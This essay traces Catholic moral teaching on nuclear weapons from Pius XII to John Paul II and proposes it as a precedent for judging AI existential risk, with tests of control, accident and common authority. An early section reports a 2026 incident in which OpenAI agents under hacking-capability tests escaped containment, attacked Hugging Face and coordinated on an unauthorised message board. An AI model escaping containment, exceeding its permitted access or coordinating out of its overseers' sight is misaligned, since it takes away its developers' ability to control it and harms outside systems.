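# Catholic Teaching on Nuclear Annihilation as a Precedent for AI Existential Risk

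## The two dangers and how the Catholic Church teaches about them

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a teaching letter from a pope to the whole Church), on artificial intelligence. In his address, printed in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he said that the Church "has long been working for nuclear disarmament" and that, in a similar sense, people must now "disarm" AI, by which he meant freeing it from whatever turns it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death.

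Since the 1940s, popes and bishops have had to judge nuclear weapons, which could end human life. They first set limits on the weapons' use, then conditionally accepted nuclear deterrence, and from 2017 Pope Francis condemned even possessing them. Along the way they developed a set of moral tests. To say which of those tests the Vatican has applied to advanced AI, which it could apply, and which it has left aside, we need to specify which danger of AI we mean and how much authority a given Church text carries. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed human ability across most intellectual work.

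### Existential risk and three dangers of AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a collapse that people survive but civilisation never recovers from. A war fought with the full arsenals of the great powers might threaten everyone's existence. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did not, although it killed tens of thousands of people in a day. Diplomats now use the term "existential risk" for AI as well. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

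Public debate often treats as one three dangers of AI that call for different moral arguments. One is AI in weapons. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, and governments have discussed for years whether to ban them. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reported that on 30 October Leo urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban. She also quoted a joint statement from August by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, who thought the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning letting machines target people on their own. Older weapons raised similar worries about whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for mistakes. Paolo Benanti, a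 priest who advises the Vatican on AI, likened AI-powered drones to landmines in a Reuters interview carried by the Cyprus Mail.

AI in nuclear command is a different matter. Software there helps detect an incoming attack, advise leaders on how to respond, or pass on their orders. Such a system could misread satellite data and report nonexistent missiles to a president with a few minutes to decide. Any resulting destruction would be nuclear, the kind the Church has been judging since 1945, and AI would only have made it more likely. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* reports that Catholic experts met Nobel laureates in July 2025 to discuss AI and nuclear weapons.

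Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions do serious harm. The system need not be a weapon. A company might have built it to write software or do research. Nobody has to intend the harm, which separates loss of control from misuse, such as a terrorist using an AI system to help design a pathogen. Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, distinguished the two when he asked the UN Security Council for common standards to test models for "loss of control risks and misuse risks". A loss of control can be local and temporary, and it becomes existential only if the harm is total or irreversible.

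Vatican speakers do not always say which of these dangers they mean. In his October appeal, Leo asked for limits on autonomous weapons, but he also wrote that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled", which fits loss of control at least as well. Benanti's nuclear comparison concerns a different danger. He told Reuters that nuclear weapons can destroy humanity, while manipulated AI content can destroy people's capacity "to stay together as a society". That is a grave harm, but it need not end humanity, so a nuclear comparison from Rome is not necessarily a claim about extinction.

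### The dispute over loss of control in late 2026

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a concrete case of AI systems escaping their restraints. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, the company's models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems. METR found that roughly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board.

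This incident is limited evidence, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, the damage it described was to computers, and people regained control. Still, the agents had defeated barriers that OpenAI, one of the leading developers, had put up to contain them, and the company itself judged that their actions did not match the goals of the tasks it had set.

Two months later, on 23 September, the heads of several AI companies briefed the Security Council. Amodei told it that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to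 build new global governance. At the session, described in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent". According to Yeni Safak, he also told governments not to believe firms that say they are trapped in a race, since the race results from the firms' own choices.

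People who know the technology well disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might come. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Altman, who has also spoken of losing the future, cautioned the Council against both "doomerism" and blind optimism, as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) notes. President Trump has called warnings about AI risks a "hoax". IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026) contrasts this with Leo's remark to reporters on the papal plane that experts' concerns were not "fake news". Leo also said on that flight that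 he was not "in panic mode", as Dulle (2026) reports in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on evidence, because there is no series of past cases from which anyone could calculate the odds of losing control of AI. After August 1945, a pope needed no forecast to know what an atomic bomb did to a city. He could be unsure whether leaders would use it again, or whether a small nuclear war would stay small, but the weapon's power was plain. Informed people dispute whether a catastrophic loss of control of AI can happen at all. Catholic teaching has a way of handling disputed facts, which starts with the rank of the Church document and the kind of claim it makes.

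### How far a Church document binds

Catholics call the teaching authority of the pope and bishops the Magisterium. Its most authoritative teaching is infallible, and covers divine revelation and whatever people need to preserve and explain it. The Magisterium also claims authority over the precepts of natural law, the moral rules that Catholics hold human reason can recognise without revelation. Paragraphs 2035 and 2036 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (United States Conference of Catholic Bishops) cover both kinds of authority. The authority over natural law allows a pope to teach about nuclear weapons or AI. No pope or council has issued an infallible definition on either, and the relevant texts carry varying degrees of lesser authority.

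| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example | Rough weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conciliar constitution | The world's bishops in council, together with the pope | *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) | The highest of the six |
| Encyclical | The pope, to the whole Church and often to everyone | *Pacem in Terris* (1963); *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) | Among the weightiest forms of a pope's ordinary teaching |
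| Doctrinal note | Vatican departments, called dicasteries, with the pope's approval | *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), on AI | Official teaching, below an encyclical |
| Papal message or speech | The pope, for an occasion or an audience | The World Day of Peace messages, one each January since 1968 | Lighter, though repetition adds to it |
| Bishops' pastoral letter | A bishop or a national conference of bishops | *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) | Local, and mixed within a single letter |
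| Diplomatic statement | The Holy See, the Church's central government, which signs treaties and speaks at the UN | Archbishop Renato Martino's statement to the UN's disarmament committee in October 1993 | Policy in line with doctrine; it defines none |

The top row is the least disputed. The *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (Vatican, 2006) says that in *Gaudium et Spes* the Magisterium "at its highest level" addressed worldly affairs at length for the first time. There is no equivalent council document on AI, because no council has met since 1965. The order of the lower rows is less strict than the table makes it look. A doctrinal note on a point of faith may well outweigh a papal speech to a visiting delegation, and a speech in which a pope plainly means to settle a moral question may outweigh a passing remark in an encyclical.

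Under paragraph 80 of the *Compendium*, quoted in Van Thuan Observatory's *What are the limits of the Catholic social teaching* (2025), a teaching's weight depends on what kind of teaching it is, how independent it is of changing circumstances, and how often the Church invokes it. The last factor matters a good deal for nuclear weapons because Francis first condemned their possession in a speech, and a judgement first made in a speech gains weight as popes repeat it. The rule can be difficult to apply. Samuel Gregg, a Catholic critic of the *Compendium*, complained in *A Lost Opportunity* that its editors mixed citations from texts of very different authority and left readers to guess how much each one counted. He also warned that people often give great importance to judgements that depended on the conditions of their time.

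Statements within a single Church document can carry different authority. In the USCCB's *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), their letter on nuclear war, the American bishops said they were sometimes restating moral principles that bind everyone and sometimes applying those principles to particular cases. The opening paragraphs, available in Ascension Press' *The Challenge of Peace Sample Section*, give the immunity of non-combatants and proportionality as examples of binding principles. The applications rested on prudential judgements, or practical assessments of circumstances that can change. Catholics owed these applications serious consideration but could reach other conclusions if they read the facts differently. Ten years later, the USCCB (1993) drew the same distinction in *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace* and added that many people who shared the bishops' values would disagree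 with their specific conclusions.

For nuclear weapons, "never attack civilians deliberately" is a principle, and "a limited nuclear strike would not stay limited" is a judgement about how generals and governments behave. For AI, "nobody may gamble with the survival of others for private gain" would be a principle, while "this model could escape its developers' control" is a factual claim on which a pope has no special competence. Leo acknowledged this in May: "We do not possess technical answers." A Catholic can therefore reject forecasts of loss of control without dissenting from Church teaching, but that defence would not apply to one who accepted the forecasts and was indifferent to the danger.

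### Just war, double effect and deterrence

The nuclear documents repeatedly use three pieces of moral reasoning. One is the just war criteria, the traditional conditions for going to war and for fighting it. A government may take up arms only against a grave and lasting wrong, with legitimate authority and a right intention, as a last resort, with a serious prospect of success, and when the war will not cause worse evils than the one it is meant to stop. During the fighting, discrimination forbids any deliberate attack on civilians, and proportionality forbids harm that outweighs the good being defended. An invaded country may therefore shell the invader's tank columns, but it may not flatten the invader's capital to break the population's morale, however just its cause. These criteria rest on a right of defence. Pope Leo XIV reaffirmed that right at his general audience of 25 November 2026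 while appealing for an end to the arms race, according to News' *Pope Leo XIV urges world to break ‘ideological and economic chains’* (2026).

The principle of double effect, in its usual form, permits an act that causes foreseen but unintended harm if it meets four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is weighty enough to justify the harm. Suppose a pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill a family living next door. The raid may be permissible if the factory matters enough, because the deaths contribute nothing to the mission, which would succeed just as well if no one lived nearby. A pilot who bombs the family's street to horrify the enemy into surrendering needs those deaths for the plan to work, and no military gain can excuse that.

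Loss of control would count as unintended harm, since no developer plans it. But the textbook cases assume that the agent knows roughly what the side effect will be. A developer weighing a small, disputed chance of unlimited harm has no such estimate to use in applying the fourth condition.

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. For example, a state keeps missile submarines at sea and lets its rival know that it will answer a nuclear strike on its territory with one of its own. But the retaliation may fall on cities, and the principle of discrimination forbids such an attack even in response to an identical one. This raises the question of whether a government may threaten what it may not do. If it means the threat, it has already formed a conditional intention to kill civilians. If it is bluffing, it still has to train crews who would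 obey the order to fire, because a rival who saw through the bluff would no longer be deterred.

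## 1943 to 1965: Pius XII, Pacem in Terris and Gaudium et Spes

Pius XII gave the first papal warning about nuclear energy in an address to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a group of eminent scientists attached to the Holy See. The Vatican's list of his speeches dates the address to 21 February 1943. He mentioned neither deterrence nor weapons. Most of his *Discourse to the Plenary Session of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* is philosophy of science. He asked whether the laws of nature are strict or merely statistical, and whether people know things themselves or only their own images of them. Partway through, he described an "astonishing phenomenon" he had found in a recent article by the physicist Max Planck, a member of the Academy.

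The phenomenon was the chain reaction. A neutron that splits a uranium atom frees two or three more neutrons, and each of those may split another atom. If the collisions multiply unchecked, a cubic metre of uranium oxide powder can release enough energy in less than a hundredth of a second to lift a billion tons 27 kilometres. Planck thought that engineers could not yet use so violent a process, but that a "uranium machine", now called a reactor, was no longer a fantasy. Its builders would have to slow the reaction and keep it from exploding. Otherwise, Pius told the academicians, there might be a catastrophe for the site itself and for "our whole planet".

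In the English text of the speech, Pius described a machine that runs out of control. He was passing on a physicist's estimate and drew no moral rule from it. Later readers have treated the speech as a warning about the bomb. Cindy Wooden of Catholic News Service writes that Pius foresaw catastrophe if people used fission to make weapons and that he insisted on peaceful uses only, but he did neither in the English text. The speech is therefore poor evidence that the Church judged nuclear weapons before they existed, though it does show that the first nuclear disaster a pope spoke of was an accident.

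### The control test of 1954

Pius's moral ruling came eleven years later, after he had narrowed the causes for which a state could go to war. In his 1944 Christmas message he said that the idea of war as a fit way to settle disputes between states was obsolete, and in 1948 he called a war of aggression a sin and an outrage. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant ethicist at Princeton and a defender of just war theory, quotes both statements in *The Vatican Council on Modern War* (1966) and notes that Pius always made an exception for self-defence. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* describes the change similarly: because modern weapons were so devastating, a state could no longer go to war to punish an offence or recover territory, but it could still defend itself.

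On 30 September 1954 Pius spoke to the World Medical Association at Castel Gandolfo, his summer residence. The doctors had put bacteriological, chemical and atomic war on their programme, and he took up the question of whether a doctor could help develop such weapons. That depended, he said, on whether "A.B.C." warfare (atomic, biological and chemical) was permissible at all. Pius XII (1954), in *Address to Participants in the VIII Congress of the World Medical Association*, answered in five steps:

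1. A state may fight a modern all-out war only if an injustice forces it to, and the injustice must be obvious, extremely serious and impossible to stop by other means. Anyone who launches such a war on other grounds deserves the severest national and international penalties.
2. Nobody may even ask whether A.B.C. warfare is lawful unless it is absolutely necessary for self-defence under those conditions.
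3. Even then, governments must do everything they can to prevent it by international agreement, or else set clear and strict limits on its use, so that its effects go no further than defence requires.
4. If using the weapon would spread the evil so far that people could not control it at all, its use is immoral.
5. That is because the user would no longer be defending anything against injustice. He would be annihilating "all human life within the radius of action", which is never permissible.

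The fourth step is the control test, under which a general with a just cause, a right intention and a purely military target may still be acting immorally if he cannot say where the harm will stop. This differs from the rule of discrimination, which concerns what the attacker aims at. If a general releases a bacterial agent over an enemy garrison, for example, and the soldiers carry the infection into nearby towns and across the border, he fails the control test even though he wished the townspeople no harm.

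The test has a high threshold. In one English version, people must be "wholly incapable" of controlling the evil. In the Pius XII text that the Vatican publishes in Spanish, the evil "se escapa totalmente al control del hombre" (totally escapes human control), and Time's version has "entirely escape". All three versions require a total loss of control, so a weapon whose effects people can partly contain would seem to pass. A nuclear depth charge used against a submarine in mid-ocean would probably pass.

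It is less clear how Pius would have judged a bomb of known power that falls where the crew drops it. Its effects are in one sense under control, yet it kills everyone within a radius its designers could have predicted. The fifth step appears to forbid that too, although Pius offered it as an explanation of the fourth. He did not separate loss of control from mass killing, but either can occur without the other. A mild epidemic may escape all control and kill few people, while a precisely aimed bomb may kill a whole city. The distinction hardly matters for the largest weapons, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to apply the test to something other than a bomb.

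Pius did not forbid possession. The notes printed with the speech repeated passages from two addresses he had given in October 1953. In one, he said that no nation could lose the right to arm itself for self-defence, "even in our day". In the other, he said that a nation might be obliged to "suffer injustice" if a war would do damage out of all proportion to the injustice it was meant to stop. This is a hard teaching, since it could require a government with a just cause to give in. He declined to discuss whether a state could answer an A.B.C. attack in kind. He said that the same principles would settle the matter, and that a prior question was whether governments could outlaw such warfare by treaty.

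Pius told 450 doctors that if such a war ever became justifiable, the question of a doctor's part in it could then arise, and that he would prefer doctors to stay out. This was not a flat prohibition, and it was milder than the opening of Papers Past's *Pope's Warning On Atom Warfare*, a press report of the time, in which he warns them to have nothing to do with developing these weapons.

Eleven years later, the world's bishops cited this speech in a footnote to the Vatican's *Gaudium et spes* (1965), where they adopted recent popes' condemnations of total war. Speeches to professional congresses rank low among Church documents, but the citation gives this one more weight.

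### Fear, accident and trust in *Pacem in Terris*

The Cuban missile crisis came between the speech and the footnote, in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. EBSCO's *Pacem in Terris by John XXIII* recounts that Pope John XXIII corresponded with both President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He also publicly begged governments to hear humanity's cry for peace. He was already ill with the cancer that killed him in June 1963. On 11 April 1963 he issued *Pacem in Terris*, an encyclical on peace addressed to "all men of good will" as well as to Catholics.

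In the paragraphs on armaments in *Pacem in Terris* (109 to 119), John XXIII (1963) first wrote that rich countries were spending vast intellectual and material resources on arms, which burdened their own people and deprived poorer countries of help they needed to develop. He explained that the spending grew because most people believed that only an equal balance of arms could keep the peace. Each country that increased its strength therefore provoked others to increase theirs, and once one had atomic weapons, others felt justified in making them. A government could reason like this without being aggressive, and John accepted in paragraph 128 that states which claimed to be arming only to deter others were probably sincere.

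People consequently lived in constant fear, and John thought they were right to. He found it hard to believe that any leader would deliberately take responsibility for starting a nuclear war, but he added that "some chance and unforeseen circumstance" could start one. This possibility weakens the usual case for deterrence, which is that no sane ruler will attack a country able to destroy his own. John granted that the weapons' monstrous power acted as a deterrent. But fear does not prevent a false alarm or a misunderstood order, and it puts a ruler under more pressure to act on a false alarm. John also worried that continued nuclear tests could endanger various forms of life on earth, even without a war.

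He did not estimate the chance of an accident. He seems to have thought that a real possibility of such great harm was enough to make disarmament urgent, though he did not say how small the risk would have to be for a government to accept it.

In paragraph 112, he called for an end to the arms race, simultaneous reductions by all sides, a ban on nuclear weapons, and a general disarmament agreement with "an effective system of mutual control". Mutual control means that each side can check what the others are doing. A government that gave up its missiles on the strength of a rival's promise alone would put its people at risk if the rival broke it. Simultaneous, inspected cuts would reduce that risk.

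In the next paragraph John went beyond arms control. He wrote that peace had to rest on mutual trust, which an equal supply of weapons could never provide. Disarmament had to reach "men's very souls" or governments would never finish it. He did not directly answer the objection that rivals who trust each other don't need inspectors and rivals who don't will cheat. The two paragraphs fit together best if inspection comes first and trust grows from a record of kept agreements. John thought the goal worth pursuing because reason required it, everyone longed to be free of the threat of war, and individuals, families and nations would all benefit. These reasons do not prove that trust is achievable, but John thought it was, because common sense called for it.

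### The translation of paragraph 127

Paragraph 127 of *Pacem in Terris*, where John turned to war itself, has never had a single English text. The version now on the Vatican's website says that in the atomic age "it no longer makes sense" to treat war as a fit instrument for repairing a violation of justice. Another English edition says it is "contrary to reason" to hold that war is a suitable way "to restore rights which have been violated". The Council quoted the same sentence in a footnote, and the English translation of that footnote calls the belief "irrational" and speaks of "vindicating violated rights". The Latin phrase is *alienum a ratione*, foreign to reason, which Commonweal describes as a translation of an Italian original. The American bishops said in their edition that they had made many changes to the first English text, some of them important, after the official Latin reached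 them.

"No longer makes sense" is weaker than "irrational", since a policy can make little sense without being contrary to reason. The bigger issue is which wars John had in mind. "Restore", "repair" and "vindicate" all suggest a wrong that someone has already committed. The traditional example is a state that goes to war to recover a province it lost years ago, whereas a country under invasion is trying to stop an injustice still in progress. A broader reading, that war can never again serve justice, would end the just war tradition and deny an invaded country the right to resist.

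Ramsey read the sentence in this narrower way. He thought John, like Pius, had ruled out war to right old wrongs but left open war to repel a present attack, though John "could not bring himself" to say so expressly. The wording supports Ramsey, as does the Council's decision two and a half years later to quote the sentence and affirm the right of defence in the same chapter. The bishops would probably not have done this if they thought John had abolished that right. A loose translation of the encyclical does, however, give some support to reading it as an absolute rejection of war.

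### The case for a worldwide public authority

Treaties need someone to keep them in force, and in paragraphs 130 to 145 John asked who could do that for the whole world. He argued that states had come to depend on one another, so none could secure its own prosperity or safety alone. In the past, rulers could provide well enough for the common good of the whole human family, which he called the universal common good, through diplomacy and treaties. They no longer could, above all in keeping the peace. John did not blame the rulers, who were sincere and met often. They were equals, so none had the authority to settle matters for the rest.

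John wrote that public authority exists to promote the common good, and that the moral order requires it to be able to do so. A town council can manage a town's water supply, but a river that runs through three provinces needs a national government. Because some problems now affected the whole world, he concluded that the moral order demanded a public authority with worldwide power and means.

John set conditions on this authority. All nations had to consent to it, because if powerful nations imposed it, others would fear that it served the few or a single country, and he thought they would be right to refuse. It had to aim at protecting human rights. It also had to respect subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should take on only what lower ones cannot manage. He treated the United Nations as a start, praised its Universal Declaration of Human Rights with some reservations,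 and hoped the UN would adapt its structure to the size of its tasks.

There is some tension between these conditions. John wrote that the world authority should not limit what states did in their own sphere or take over their functions. But an authority that could enforce a nuclear ban would have to limit states' own defence, which powerful states regard as their most vital function. Subsidiarity gives an answer in principle, since defence against nuclear attack is a task that no state can manage alone. John showed why the world needed such an authority, but he did not show how to get the states with the most weapons to accept one that could take those weapons away.

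### *Gaudium et Spes* and the destruction of cities

The bishops of the Second Vatican Council, which John had opened in 1962, adopted his proposal. In December 1965 they approved *Gaudium et Spes*, a document on the Church in the modern world. Part of its last chapter is about war.

The bishops began paragraph 79 by condemning the methodical extermination of a people, nation or ethnic minority as a horrendous crime. They said that blind obedience does not excuse soldiers who take part, and that those who openly resist such orders deserve the highest praise. They also thought that laws should treat conscientious objectors humanely, provided that they serve the community in some other way. But the bishops did not adopt pacifism, a point the article *Catholic Pacifism* also argues. They held that governments kept the right of legitimate defence, once they had tried every peaceful means, as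 long as war remained a danger and no international authority had enough power to prevent it. The Council thus made the right of self-defence depend partly on the absence of the worldwide authority John wanted.

Paragraph 80 of Gaudium et Spes concerns "scientific weapons", a term wide enough to cover chemical and biological arms as well as nuclear ones. Gaudium et Spes warns that if the great powers used their arsenals to the full, each side would slaughter the other almost completely. It concludes that war must be evaluated "with an entirely new attitude", a phrase the Vatican repeated in its 2025 note on AI.

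The Latin is *mente omnino nova*, literally "with an entirely new mind". In Catholic Exchange's *A Tale of Two Translations* (2003), the American Catholic writer George Weigel objected to the usual English translation, which uses "attitude", and preferred a later one, "a completely fresh appraisal". He argued that "attitude" suggests that something was wrong with the Church's long reflection on war and that a change of heart would cure it, while "appraisal" calls for intellectual work to fit the old principles to new weapons and institutions. The surrounding paragraphs only partly support him. The rule the bishops went on to declare was an old one, but in the usual English version they also asked for "reformed attitudes" in paragraph 81 and a change of heart in paragraph 82. They evidently wanted both new thinking and a change of heart, so Weigel's criticism of people who forgot the thinking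 is more convincing than his case for the translation.

The bishops stated the rule in a formal declaration, which has the most solemn wording in the chapter. It calls any act of war "aimed indiscriminately" at destroying entire cities or large areas together with their people "a crime against God and man himself", and condemns it without hesitation or qualification.

Ramsey thought that this changed the basis of Church teaching. Recent popes had mostly argued from proportionality: modern weapons did so much damage that a war begun in defence could turn into the subjugation of another people. The Council kept that argument but put discrimination above it. A government that believes its whole civilisation is at stake can use proportionality to make almost any number of deaths look worth it, whereas discrimination forbids attacking a city's population whatever the stakes. Ramsey had defended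 this principle for years and admitted that he might be "inordinately gratified", so his reading deserves some caution, but the Council's wording supports him on this point.

The declaration is narrower than some reports suggested. Ramsey complained that a New York Times dispatch on 8 December 1965 reported that the Council had called the use of nuclear weapons of mass destruction a crime. The bishops condemned a kind of act, whatever the weapon. Burning down a city with ordinary incendiaries is a crime under the declaration, while a nuclear strike on warships far out at sea may not be. A harder case is a commander who targets a missile base on the edge of a city, knowing that the blast will kill most of the inhabitants. He could say that he aimed at the base, but his defence would then depend on double effect and on whether any military gain could justify so many deaths. The bishops did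 not address that case, and nuclear planners have every reason to describe their targets that way.

Pius's test of control remains in this paragraph mainly through the footnote. Some who followed the earlier debates had wanted the Council to base its judgement on indiscriminate killing rather than on technical categories such as "nuclear" or "uncontrollable" weapons, and the final text does so. The bishops still worried about another kind of control. Modern weapons, they wrote, give those who have them "a kind of occasion" for committing such crimes, and "a certain inexorable chain of events" can drive people to atrocious decisions. John had feared that a war might start by chance, whereas the Council feared escalation, in which leaders make each decision themselves and each one makes the next harder to avoid. Ramsey stressed that an occasion is not a compulsion and that the bishops would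 not have begged leaders to reflect if they thought them powerless. That seems right, though the warning also implies that leaders should reflect before the chain begins.

### The arms race and Hannan's protest

In paragraph 81 the bishops described the case for deterrence without saying whether it was right. A country's defence seemed to depend on its ability to retaliate at once, so its growing stock of arms also deterred attack, and "many regard" this as the most effective way of keeping "peace of a sort". The next sentence begins "Whatever be the facts about this method of deterrence" and turns to the arms race, about which the bishops were much more definite. They said it was not a safe way to preserve peace and was making the causes of war worse. They also called it "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity", one that hurt the poor to an intolerable degree.

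The claim about the poor does not depend on war breaking out. Governments were spending extravagant sums on new weapons while they could find no adequate remedy for the world's misery. Even if a missile is never fired, the state that built it could have spent the money on clinics or irrigation. A government that saves money on missiles will not necessarily give it to the poor, but that does little to excuse the spending when the government has the money and can see the need.

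The Council largely followed John on how to escape the trap. People had to use the "interlude granted us from above" to find better ways of settling disputes, and to work for the day when nations could outlaw war by consent. Outlawing war "undoubtedly" required a universal public authority with the power to safeguard security, justice and rights for all. (These sentences are in paragraph 81 of the Vatican's English text and in 82 of another edition of *Gaudium et spes*.) Ramsey thought the Council was even clearer than John about the need for a single world authority. In the meantime, states had to disarm together, at an equal pace and with workable safeguards. The bishops expressly did not ask any state to disarm alone. In paragraph 82 of the Vatican text, they praised leaders who were trying to prevent war, but added that those leaders could do little while hatred and contempt divided their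 peoples.

The Council reached its guarded position on deterrence after a long argument in which Philip Hannan played a leading part. He was an auxiliary bishop in Washington when the debate began and Archbishop of New Orleans by the end. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* mentions that he had served as a chaplain to American paratroopers in the Second World War. According to The Spectator's *Catholics and the Nuclear Dilemma*, the first draft would have condemned nuclear weapons without qualification. Hannan, Archbishop Beck of Liverpool and others criticised it at the Council's third session, in 1964, and the drafters revised it to let states possess the weapons but not use them aggressively.

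Other bishops did not want the Council to approve possession either. Ramsey reports that a draft once contained a paragraph treating possession for deterrence as perhaps "the last road to peace now remaining in the world", but the drafters took it out. Opponents of the paragraph felt that even if the Council could not condemn the weapons, it should not endorse them.

Hannan tried again in the last weeks of the Council. Ramsey, drawing on New York Times reports of 17 November and 5 December 1965, describes a group of eleven prelates, five of them American, who acted at Hannan's prompting. They took the draft to mean that growing nuclear stocks made war more likely, which would have come close to condemning the countries that held them. They wanted the Council to state plainly that deterrence made war less likely. Hannan apparently also hoped the bishops would drop the ban on aggressive war,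 so that a state could again fight to redress a wrong. Ramsey thought this was almost bound to fail after what recent popes had said.

The protest failed. The bishops neither condemned nor endorsed possession in the text they approved. Ramsey denied that this was merely a compromise. He thought it roughly true that deterrence both lessens and aggravates the danger of war, since it may hold off an attack today while increasing the distrust that leads to one later.

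Historians and journalists still describe the result differently. Time says that American and European bishops persuaded the Council to accept deterrence, "grudgingly". Ramsey went further and argued that those who maintain deterrence are doing permissible work, and even God's will, because deterrence had helped produce the interlude for which the bishops gave thanks. This reads too much into a prayer of thanks. The bishops said that the interlude came from above and did not name an earthly cause. "Many regard" reports an opinion, and "whatever be the facts" leaves open whether that opinion is correct. The Council tolerated deterrence in the sense that it let the practice continue without judging it, and popes and bishops had to take up the question again in the 1980s.

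The Latin text of paragraph 79 of Gaudium et Spes includes a warning that having military power does not make every military or political use of it lawful. Ramsey noticed that the translation published in the New York Times omitted this sentence, and it is still missing from the Vatican's English text. A deterrent threat is clearly a political use of weapons. The sentence does not settle whether such threats are wrong, but it shows that the bishops treated having military power and using it as separate questions, which is harder to see in the English.

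### Five tests

These texts yield five tests, which differ in how strictly they bind and when they apply. The tests of control and indiscriminate effect forbid an act outright if the facts are as feared. The tests of accident and injury to the poor count against keeping and multiplying the weapons even if nobody ever uses them, but they leave room for disagreement about how much risk or harm is too much. The test of common authority applies to how governments respond to the danger. A government that keeps its own weapons safe still fails this test if it refuses to work with others on a danger that none of them can manage alone.

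| Test | Main source | Question | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Pius XII's address of 1954 | Could the harm spread so far that people could not contain it at all? | A moral rule, though whether a given weapon breaks it is a matter of fact |
| Accident | *Pacem in Terris* 111 | Could a catastrophe begin without anyone choosing it? | A practical judgement about risk, with no stated threshold |
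| Indiscriminate effect | *Gaudium et Spes* 80 | Would the act destroy whole cities or regions along with their people? | A binding principle, at its clearest when the attacker aims at the population |
| Injury to the poor | *Pacem in Terris* 109; *Gaudium et Spes* 81 | Does the competition use up what the poor need, even in peacetime? | A principle of justice, applied to how governments spend |
| Common authority | *Pacem in Terris* 137; *Gaudium et Spes* 81 | Is the danger too large for separate states, and have they tried to set up a shared authority by consent? | A moral demand, with the form of the institution left to political judgement |

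## 1981 to 1984: John Paul II, the scientists and the survival of humanity

Up to 1965, popes and bishops wrote little about what the world would lose if nobody survived a nuclear war. John Paul II, who became pope in 1978, made human survival a subject of papal teaching. He raised it at the United Nations in 1979 and at UNESCO in 1980, and discussed it most fully in Hiroshima on 25 February 1981. He included Japan in his tour of Asia mainly to appeal for peace in Hiroshima, according to Time's *In Hiroshima the Pope cries out against nuclear war*.

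### The two Hiroshima addresses

In his *Appeal for Peace at Hiroshima*, given at the Peace Memorial, John Paul said that nobody could predict the total consequences of a full-scale nuclear war. But even if governments used only a fraction of their weapons, one had to ask whether "the very destruction of humanity is not a real possibility". He repeated a warning from his 1979 speech that when states constantly prepare for war, they risk that somewhere "someone can set in motion the terrible mechanism of general destruction". John XXIII had also feared a war that began by chance, but John Paul warned that such a war could end the human race.

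Later that day, John Paul II spoke to scientists and to representatives of the United Nations University, a UN institution for research and advanced training. In his *Address of His Holiness John Paul II to Scientists and Representatives* (1981), he asked whether nuclear weapons, if used again, would not "probably" destroy the human family. In the argument for which the visit is best remembered, he said that people could once destroy a village, a region or even a country, but now they threatened the whole planet. From now on, he said, humanity could survive "only through a conscious choice and through a deliberate policy".

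Before nuclear weapons, the human species survived without anyone having to arrange it. Wars and plagues killed millions, but no ruler could have ended humanity. Once a few governments can end it, its survival depends on what they decide, and they have to keep deciding well for as long as people know how to build the weapons. A president who decides not to launch in one crisis protects people only until the next, which is presumably why John Paul spoke of a policy as well as a choice.

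John Paul II was less clear about what the policy should contain. He told the scientists that the future depended on "one single factor", a "moral about-face" by humanity. But a government that made one would still have to decide how many warheads to give up first and how to check what its rivals were doing. At the Peace Memorial he asked for disarmament, the banishing of all nuclear weapons and a system of law between states, without saying how to achieve them. John XXIII had been more practical, calling for simultaneous and inspected cuts.

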